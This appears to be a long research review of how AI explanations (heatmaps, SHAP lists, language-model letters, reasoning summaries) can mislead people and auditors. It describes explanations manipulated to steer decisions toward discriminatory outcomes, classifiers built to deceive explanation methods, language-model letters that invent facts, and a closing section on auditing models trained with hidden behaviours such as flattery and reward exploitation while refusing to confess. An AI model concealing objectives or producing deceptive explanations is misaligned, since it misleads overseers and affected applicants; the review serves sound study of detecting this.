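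*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) uses both heatmaps and contour lines. Whoever makes a heatmap chooses the lowest and highest values on the colour scale, and everything above the highest gets the same colour. Contours instead require choosing the lowest value at which to draw a line. With the signs dropped, a colour scale from 0 to 2 would make pixels 1, 3, 4 and 5 look equally important, while contours starting at 10 would mark only pixel 5.

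Some programs also multiply the attributions by the pixel values. *SmoothGrad* warns that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the heatmap even if the attributions have none, and that pixels with a value of zero never show up. If zero means black, the heatmap can't reveal that a model relies on a black patch in an X-ray. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) says the multiplication, which is equivalent to the original form of LRP up to a scaling factor, has some theoretical justification, but argues against it because it "artificially enhances the visualization".

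### Lists of reasons

Suppose the bank's explanation method returns six attributions towards refusal: income 0.15, debt 0.14, job length 0.12, and three features derived from the applicant's postcode with 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09. The postcode features might be local house prices, local unemployment and the local default rate. The table shows three lists the bank could print.

| Place | Separate features | Postcode features grouped | Income and debt grouped as well |
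|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income, 0.15 | postcode data, 0.28 | finances, 0.29 |
| 2 | debt, 0.14 | income, 0.15 | postcode data, 0.28 |
| 3 | job length, 0.12 | debt, 0.14 | job length, 0.12 |

The first list leaves out the postcode, although postcode data account for 41% of the total push towards refusal. A fourth line would add one postcode feature in last place. Grouping the postcode features puts them first, but the bank can move them down again by merging income and debt. All three lists report the attributions correctly.

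A feature can also be split without any intent to hide it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) coded each category as a separate feature with a value of 0 or 1, as is common. A bank that codes 50 postcode districts this way has 50 features, and each may have a small attribution.

Even a group's total depends on whether the features are grouped before or after SHAP divides the credit. Suppose a score rises by 0.30 only when income and two postcode features are all known. SHAP gives each of the three features 0.10, so the postcode data total 0.20. If the software instead treats the two postcode features as one from the start, only two features share the credit and the postcode data get 0.15.

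The bank also chooses the labels. An applicant who would object to a decision based on their postcode may not realise that "regional factors" refers to it. A label can also name something the model never used, such as "employment stability" in an example from Martens and colleagues.

Longer lists aren't necessarily better. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives the top 100 features when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. The share of the attribution that a list covers is a more useful measure than its length. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, reports a "SHAP-mass coverage" of 0.942 for its written explanations. The bank's first list covers 59% of the attribution towards refusal, and its second covers 83%.

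### Letters written from attributions

When a language model turns attributions into a letter, it can misstate some numbers and omit others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 adverse decisions about credit, employment and education, using the three features with the largest SHAP values for each decision. Another model extracted the claims from each letter, and the researchers compared them with the original data. The table shows how often the letters correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect (sign) and its rank.

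| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, loan data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The most expensive models were the most accurate. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all five and may do better, but a bank that sends many letters may prefer a cheap model.

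In 86% of the sign errors, a letter gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. The researchers call these "plausible falsehoods". In the loan data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history all sound bad but had favourable attributions. GPT-4o mini never described any of them correctly.

Some letters contained invented facts. A third of the students in one dataset were assigned remedial classes even though all three top features pointed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral sometimes described these favourable features as risks. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The low cutoff probably explains many of these decisions, since the researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failing above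 10%. The prompt contained this cutoff, but the models' explanations cited faults in the student instead.

A language model's errors can affect some groups more than others even if it treats everyone alike. In a dataset on employees, GPT-4o mini misreported the direction of the effect of having one to five years' experience in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely than men to have that much experience, so only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, received letters that gave the correct direction for the most important feature.

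A person's group can also affect the letter directly. When the researchers disclosed applicants' race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that their gender and race had played no role. Under a 250-word limit, letters with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, while the other letters mentioned 23.6%. The disclaimer may also be wrong, since other features can stand in for race and gender.

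He and Martens tested an automatic check on 100 letters from a DeepSeek model, the worst of four sets. Of these letters, 31 contained at least one error of rank, sign or value. In their system, a language model extracts the claims from a letter, a simple program compares them with the SHAP table, and the writing model receives a list of errors to correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these roles, the number of faulty letters fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. With more detailed instructions on how to fix the errors, 8 or 9 letters were still faulty. When another model also suggested improvements to the flow of the text, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets.

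Such a check depends on reliable extraction. In *How good is my story?* (2024), the extraction model found errors in every letter the researchers had scrambled. It also flagged 8 of 60 other letters, and 7 of these were wrong or ambiguous.

The check doesn't cover causal claims. One letter in He and Martens's study says that five past failures lowered a student's predicted chance of passing because many failures indicate "low educational engagement". The SHAP value supports the first half of that sentence but gives no information about engagement. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. SHAP values concern the first question, but a letter based on them can easily include an answer to the second.

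Causal stories are part of the appeal of these letters. *NEURON* scored its written explanations at 0.793 for how well they help people make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.270 for the SHAP output. A letter limited to claims that SHAP supports might lose some of this advantage.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

If a language model makes the loan decision itself, its provider decides how much of the reasoning text the bank can see, and the bank decides how much to pass on. The table shows what providers return to developers, according to their documentation from the second half of 2026 (June for Google).

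| Models | Without a special request | On request | Full reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later (Anthropic) | no reasoning text | summary | not available |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | no reasoning text | summary | not available |
| Gemini 3 series (Google) | no reasoning text | summary | not available |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXSI) | summary | summary | encrypted only |

Some defaults have become more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary unless developers turn it off, whereas newer models return an empty field unless developers ask for the summary. OpenAI may also require organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from the latest models. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar setting that developers must turn on. The entry for Grok relies on example code from SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*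 that receives a summary without requesting one.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can usually read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts of its open-weight model can return the full text, but adds that the models OpenAI hosts itself won't offer this for now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, the documentation for its testing software, notes that recent Mistral models reason before answering only if developers turn this on.

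Little is known about what the summaries leave out. Anthropic uses a different model to write them and states that they preserve the "key ideas", but gives no figures. The OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI documents have no measurements of what is lost either. Developers pay for the full reasoning and can see how long it was, so they can compare its length with the summary's. This may show that a short paragraph replaced thousands of words, but not what was left out.

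Sometimes the summary is missing. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describing the company's internal position acknowledged that two older models, o3 and o3-pro, sometimes returned no summary when developers requested one, particularly when the request also gave the model access to tools.

Checking a summary is harder than checking a letter based on SHAP values. An auditor with the SHAP table can check the sign of every value, but an auditor of a hosted model has no full text to compare with the summary. If the summary covers only income and savings, the auditor cannot tell whether the summarising model dropped a line about the branch manager's doubts or the reasoning never contained one. Even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

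### Deceptive design and rules against it

Designers call an interface a "dark pattern" if it tricks people into doing things they would not otherwise do, such as accepting a subscription. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes work that extends the idea to explanations. Possible harms include people ignoring explanations, misunderstanding how a system works and becoming anxious about algorithms.

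*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that providers could use explanations to persuade people to act against their own interests or to serve a third party. For example, a lender could tell an applicant to consolidate their debts and link to a partner's loan, even though asking for a smaller loan would also have led to approval. A provider could also exploit people's assumption that the model will stay the same. An applicant may spend a year following a counterfactual explanation without knowing that the bank has since updated its model. Stating how long the advice remains valid would reduce this risk. *Monetizing Explainable AI* suggests considering how much time, energy and money each option would require from the person.

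For heatmaps, a regulator could require providers to fix the display settings in advance, publish the code, and show a version that distinguishes positive from negative values next to any version that doesn't. Providers could still tune the settings on earlier images but could no longer adjust them for each patient.

A rule could require a list to cover a minimum share of the attribution instead of a set number of features. If the bank had to cover 80% of the attribution towards refusal, it would need to list five of the six separate features, including two that come from the postcode. If there were many features with tiny attributions, the list would become too long to read. Grouping features by their source would shorten it, but someone other than the bank should decide which features belong together.

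Before sending letters, the bank could run a check like He and Martens's. The check should compare each letter with all the attributions, not just the ones the language model received, because a letter can describe the top three features accurately and still leave out the postcode. Reasoning summaries should at least be labelled as summaries, and the provider could keep the full text for auditors.

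European law leaves much of this open. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" with a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring. The phrase does not settle whether three small postcode features count as one main element or none.

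## How readers respond to misleading explanations

A misleading explanation does less harm if readers notice something wrong with it. In the bail study, most people who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender trusted a model that used both, but nothing they saw could have revealed the omission. Readers have a better chance in most other experiments, which pair a wrong answer with an explanation meant to justify it. Someone who knows the subject or follows the reasoning closely can catch the mistake.

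These experiments test whether an explanation misleads people about the answer, not whether it misleads them about how the model reached it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and co-authors on the second question. People who saw one language-model response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

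### Trust in right and wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* describes an experiment in which 205 people, from a US university and an online job platform, each looked at 40 multiple-choice questions in subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer, correct in 10 cases and wrong in 30, and an explanation supporting it. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, wrote the explanations, each two to five sentences long. The researchers varied the reasoning (such as step-by-step derivations, analogies or what-if scenarios), the evidence (citations and statistics, equations, or neither), the tone (neutral, flattering or empathetic) and the format (plain text, or text with lists, bold type or emoji). They used the same templates for right and wrong answers.

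Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for each rating. The table leaves out the few who chose "other".

| Reason for the rating | Share of trials, wrong / correct answers | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| General view of AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

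The researchers conclude that people who rely on the explanation cannot detect a wrong answer. A non-significant difference does not prove that two averages are equal, but the estimate of the gap in the first row is fairly precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so a gap of even half a point is very unlikely.

The bigger problem is that participants chose their reasons after seeing the answer and the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would tend to choose "own knowledge", so the first row leaves out many of the cases in which people noticed a mistake. Across all trials, people rated correct answers 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. Mathematics, social science and law made up 32% of the wrong answers but only 19% of the correct ones. Giving all six subject groups equal weight raises that gap in ratings to about 0.45 points.

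No participants saw the answers without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations raised trust. Participants were also asked how much they trusted the explanation, not whether they would choose the answer. The average rating of 4.5 does not indicate strong trust, since it is only half a point above the middle of the scale.

In nearly all subjects, readers trusted explanations more when they included citations or statistics, and they usually trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or empathy. The researchers also ranked complete combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and format. With the top-ranked combination, which included citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, readers trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than correct ones. But the 126 possible combinations averaged about 15 correct-answer trials each, so chance alone could produce differences this large.

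Schneider and colleagues also found that people agreed with false reports almost as much as with true ones. They showed people a model's classifications of film reviews as positive or negative. Sometimes they reported the opposite of the model's output and highlighted words that supported the false report. The 140 people in the final analysis rated how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for true reports and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant, but far too small to protect someone reading a single explanation from being misled.

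### What an explanation adds to a bare answer

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare it with the answer alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They had 589 people rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI system labelled the headline true or false. About half the participants also got an explanation of the label, written by GPT-3, an early language model. Roughly half of the labels were wrong.

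An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the effects on people's ratings:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from a misleading explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made wrong labels more convincing, but the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect for both true and false headlines. For false headlines, misleading explanations were less effective when they did not logically support the label, so some readers must have paid attention to the argument.

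Danry and colleagues report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The larger change does not necessarily mean that misleading explanations are more persuasive, because if people's first ratings already lean towards the truth, honest explanations have less room to change them.

The earlier version also included trivia questions, but at least one had the wrong answer. The answer key marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

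Palod and colleagues used problems that people could not easily solve themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table compares five groups of 25 people. The shares of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the other two columns.

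| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, so their figures do not support their claim that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

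Arguments for and against the answer look most promising, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But overall, these people were only as accurate as those who saw the full reasoning text, and the groups were too small to show which format is best.

### Explanations built to steer decisions

Someone who wants to influence a decision can train a model of readers' behavior and use it to design explanations, rather than guess which ones will work. Li and Yin did this in their 2024 paper *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

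They first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether it is toxic. Each person saw an AI's recommendation with attributions from LIME or SHAP, or with altered versions of them. A small neural network $H$ then learned to predict a person's decision from the case $x$, the recommendation $y_m$ and the attributions $e$. It was right in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the task. To push people towards a target decision $\hat y_h$, the researchers searched for new attributions $e'$:

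$$\min_{e'}\ L\bigl(H(x,y_m,e'),\,\hat y_h\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)=\mathrm{sign}(y_m)$$

$L$ is small when $H$ predicts the target decision. The condition keeps the attributions consistent with the recommendation.

Suppose a loan officer sees a recommendation to approve a loan, with attributions towards approval of 0.30 for income, 0.25 for savings and −0.10 for the length of the loan. Someone who wants the officer to refuse could change these to 0.15, 0.05 and −0.18. The total would fall from 0.45 to 0.02, which still supports approval, but only slightly. This method replaces the attributions themselves, whereas changing a colour scale or grouping features alters how true attributions look. The search for replacement values starts from random numbers and never runs the AI model, so its results reflect what sways readers, not what influenced the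 recommendation.

The main experiment used discriminatory targets, such as judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women do not, or that Black defendants will reoffend and white defendants will not. All participants received the same recommendations. Compared with LIME or SHAP, the manipulated attributions significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for biased text. These were three of eight comparisons, covering two error rates in each of four tasks. The method can therefore shift people's decisions, but not reliably in every task.

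In Li and Yin's study, participants rated the manipulated attributions about as transparent and useful as the real ones. Li and Yin infer that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. But Li and Yin did not ask anyone to look for manipulation, so it is unclear how many people would have found it if warned.

The researchers also used the method to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct, which improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. Like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, these attributions helped people without being faithful to the AI model.

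### Explanations with no content

Even an empty reason can persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said they had to make copies, which adds nothing to the request. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

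In 2019, Eiband and co-authors compared empty explanations with real ones in an app that recommended meals. People reported similar trust with either kind. Only 30 people took part, divided among three groups, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds work equally well.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a simulated loan-approval task, which is closer to the bank's situation. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Having an explanation mattered most to novices. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since an interactive explanation gives people more to examine.

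Some explanations in *When AI Persuades* also had little content, such as the baseline example "The answer is A based on the model's prediction." In medicine and engineering, people trusted plain rationales about as much as more elaborate forms of reasoning. But many of the plain explanations also contained citations or visual emphasis, so the comparison does not separately measure trust in explanations with little content.

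People can also trust advice that comes with no explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked. The large effect of labels without explanations on belief in headlines fits this pattern.

### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Suppose an AI is wrong in a fifth of cases and checking always gives the right answer. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per case. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would bother.

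In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path, which went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance, compared with the suggestion alone, in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, although they described the same path. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version.

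Over-reliance is therefore not inevitable. But the experiments don't show that people can resist a dishonest explanation, because every explanation openly showed the AI's mistake. Mazes also leave little room for dishonesty, since any path to a wrong exit has to cross a wall. A dishonest designer could still give the path as written directions, which are accurate but make the crossing hard to find.

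### Difficulty, knowledge and motivation

The two bodies of research seem to disagree about difficult tasks. In the maze experiments, explanations helped only when the task was hard. In *When AI Persuades*, people did worst on the hard questions. On easy questions, they trusted correct answers more than wrong ones (an average of 4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones (4.73 against 4.53). A language model rated the difficulty of the questions, so its ratings may not match what participants found hard.

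The effect of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. Following a highlighted line takes little effort even in a large maze, but an explanation of a hard medical question may be as hard to check as the question is to answer. One explanation in the study cites a physiology textbook with its ISBN. A reader could look up the book, but few would do so for one survey question. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions when they help people verify the answer, and otherwise tend to raise trust whether the answer is right or wrong.

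Checking is easier for readers who know the subject. In *When AI Persuades*, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted correct answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones. The gap was also larger among people with a bachelor's or master's degree (0.56 and 0.59) than among those with some college education (0.19). *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) found that explanations hardly affected trust when people already knew the disease.

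In the headline experiment, people who considered themselves well informed about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a misleading explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason, but they had no objective measure of knowledge to test this.

Trust also varied by subject, though the reason is less clear. In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones, while in mathematics, law and history they trusted wrong answers less, by at least a point. The researchers suggest that people can scrutinise reasoning more easily in these last three subjects. That seems right for mathematics, but many history questions are as factual as medical ones, and participants may simply have known more history.

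Even an easy check does not help people who have no reason to make it. Reading a film review is usually enough to judge whether it is positive, yet participants in the study by Schneider and colleagues accepted false reports almost as readily as true ones. They made 25 such judgements in an online survey and may not have read closely.

A refused loan applicant has a strong reason to check the letter explaining the decision, and can spot a misstatement of their income or savings. If the letter states their savings correctly but wrongly gives those savings as the reason for the refusal, knowing their own finances does not help them detect the error.

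## How much an explanation proves about a model's behaviour

An explanation is evidence about a model only to the extent that the explanation would have been different if the model were different. If a bank would send an applicant the same letter whether or not its model used gender, the applicant can't learn from the letter whether gender played a part, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

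### What a clean explanation is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a bank's model is biased against women, and asks for an explanation of one refusal. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Call the explanation clean if gender is not among the main reasons. A fair model gets a clean explanation 95% of the time and a biased model 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance of bias after a clean explanation:

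$$P(\text{biased}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{0.30\times0.10}{0.30\times0.10+0.70\times0.95}\approx0.04$$

Out of 1,000 such banks, 300 have biased models, and 30 of those models get clean explanations. The other 700 have fair models, of which 665 get clean explanations. Only 30 of the 695 clean explanations therefore come from biased models.

Now suppose the bank can choose among methods, settings and random seeds, and gets a clean explanation for a biased model 90% of the time. Then 270 of 935 clean explanations come from biased models, so a clean explanation lowers the chance of bias only from 30% to 29%, even though the regulator could be looking at the same chart as when the bank had no choice.

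How strongly a clean explanation shows that a model is fair depends only on the ratio between the rates at which fair and biased models get one. If a biased model is at least as likely as a fair one to get a clean explanation, getting one is no evidence of fairness. Slack and colleagues built a deceptive classifier that met this condition on the COMPAS dataset, where LIME never ranked race as its most important feature.

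Asking for more explanations helps less than one might expect. If the bank can hide bias 90% of the time, there is still a 20% chance of bias after ten clean explanations, assuming each is an independent test. But a bank whose model has two rules may pass all ten for the same reason.

The realistic rate depends on who provides the explanation and what they stand to gain from it. The same SHAP chart can be good evidence for a bank's engineers but nearly useless to an applicant the bank refused.

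Nobody knows these rates for a particular bank. Researchers can estimate them for an explanation method by building models with known faults, then counting how often the explanations reveal the faults and how often they wrongly indicate a fault in a sound model.

### Methods that ignore what the model learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained network at all. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, but it could only guess on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

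The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it computes the gradient, produced almost the same heatmaps no matter how many layers the researchers had randomised. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. Such a heatmap is not evidence of what the network learned, though it may look convincing.

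Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. After the researchers randomised the model's top layers, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the signed attributions no longer correlated with the original ones. Someone who saw only the unsigned picture could easily think nothing had changed.

Passing these tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights in some way. Heo and colleagues forced Grad-CAM heatmaps to highlight the frame of every picture, and those heatmaps also depended on the weights.

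Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, say explanations should differ whenever two models make similar predictions for different reasons. Their test, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how well those features predict the model's output, using the real records most similar on them. In their experiments, AXE caught every explanation from a discriminatory model that switched rules to deceive the explanation method.

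AXE evaluates an explanation by measuring how well the features it highlights predict the model's output. It works well against a model that uses a prohibited feature while its explanation highlights harmless ones, provided the harmless features don't predict the model's decisions. If a harmless feature always matches the prohibited one, both predict the output equally well, and AXE cannot identify which one the model uses.

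### What attributions leave open

SHAP and integrated gradients do depend on the model, but they can still fail to answer simple questions about it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this under four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the reference point (or its average output over several).
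- The method is linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.
- The range of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input can vary independently of its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, and the reference point lies outside that neighbourhood.

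The theorem compares attributions with random guessing. For a yes-or-no question about a model, sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when the correct answer is no. Someone who ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a sum above 1 for every model in the class.

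An invented example with one feature shows why. An applicant wants a 48-month loan, the reference point is an 18-month loan, and two models give these risk scores:

| Length of the loan | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 44 months | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 47 months | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 48 months (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The score rises from 0.20 to 0.70 in both models, so any complete method gives the loan's length an attribution of 0.50 in both. Suppose the applicant asks whether a loan one month shorter would lower the risk score. The correct answer is yes for model A and no for model B. A rule based only on the 0.50 must give the answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so it is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$. The same problem arises with more features in models that add up a separate function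 of each feature.

The theorem is about guarantees across a whole class of models, so it doesn't mean that SHAP misleads people about every model. If the applicant already knew that the score always rises with the length of the loan, the 0.50 would answer the question. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. In this example, the gradient at 48 months would give the right answer for both models. But Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on eight datasets also gave results close to chance, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

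Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question first and then testing it directly by running the model. In the example, one run with a 47-month loan is enough, since it returns either 0.68 or 0.73. Questions about many features need more runs, but they found that this simple approach can do better than complicated attribution methods. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that, in disputes, an examiner who can test an explanation properly can usually test the decisions themselves, which makes the explanation redundant.

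### Faults planted in image classifiers

Even without deliberate deception, explanations reveal some faults much better than others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds. When the researchers removed the animals, it still gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

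Heatmaps revealed this shortcut. For all 15 methods tested, the heatmap for a full picture closely matched the one for its background alone, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. But heatmaps could hardly help anyone find a second fault, wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures, because those for mislabelled pictures looked much like the ones from a network trained with the correct labels (0.73 to 0.99).

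The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. People firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

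In these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when an inspector doesn't know the fault in advance. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of young children's hands, so that a network could estimate bone age from the tag. Their other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal changed more than 85% of its other predictions to the class linked to that signal, and as sound if it changed fewer than 10%.

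When the researchers knew about the signal and used pictures that contained it, heatmaps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes but were less effective for the blur. An inspector who doesn't know about the signal may have only pictures without it, and no method could conclusively separate faulty networks from sound ones using those. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a signal that a sound network was ignoring. An inspector could therefore miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist.

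A study with 200 participants gave similar results. It tested whether three types of explanation helped people detect a network's use of misleading signals. Only concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, helped. It did so only for visible signals, and only among participants who had learned in advance which misleading signals a network might use.

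*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal even unknown shortcuts. It bases this on comparisons between networks that have a shortcut and networks that don't. But an inspector usually has only one network, and may not notice a difference that is clear only in a comparison.

### Behaviours planted in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In a 2025 auditing game, four teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The fourth, which could only send queries to the model, failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But the teams with access to the model's internals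 also had access to its training data, so the game does not show how much the tools contributed by themselves.

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

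| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chose, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from automated test conversations | 30.9% |
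| Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The tools that worked best changed only how the auditor questioned the model. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Adjusting activations to make models more honest did the most harm, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor followed these false leads.

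Some tools helped in individual cases. In one group of runs, the auditor found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. Two of the prompting tools that use a helper model each led to 15 successes in 16 attempts.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates do not show how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

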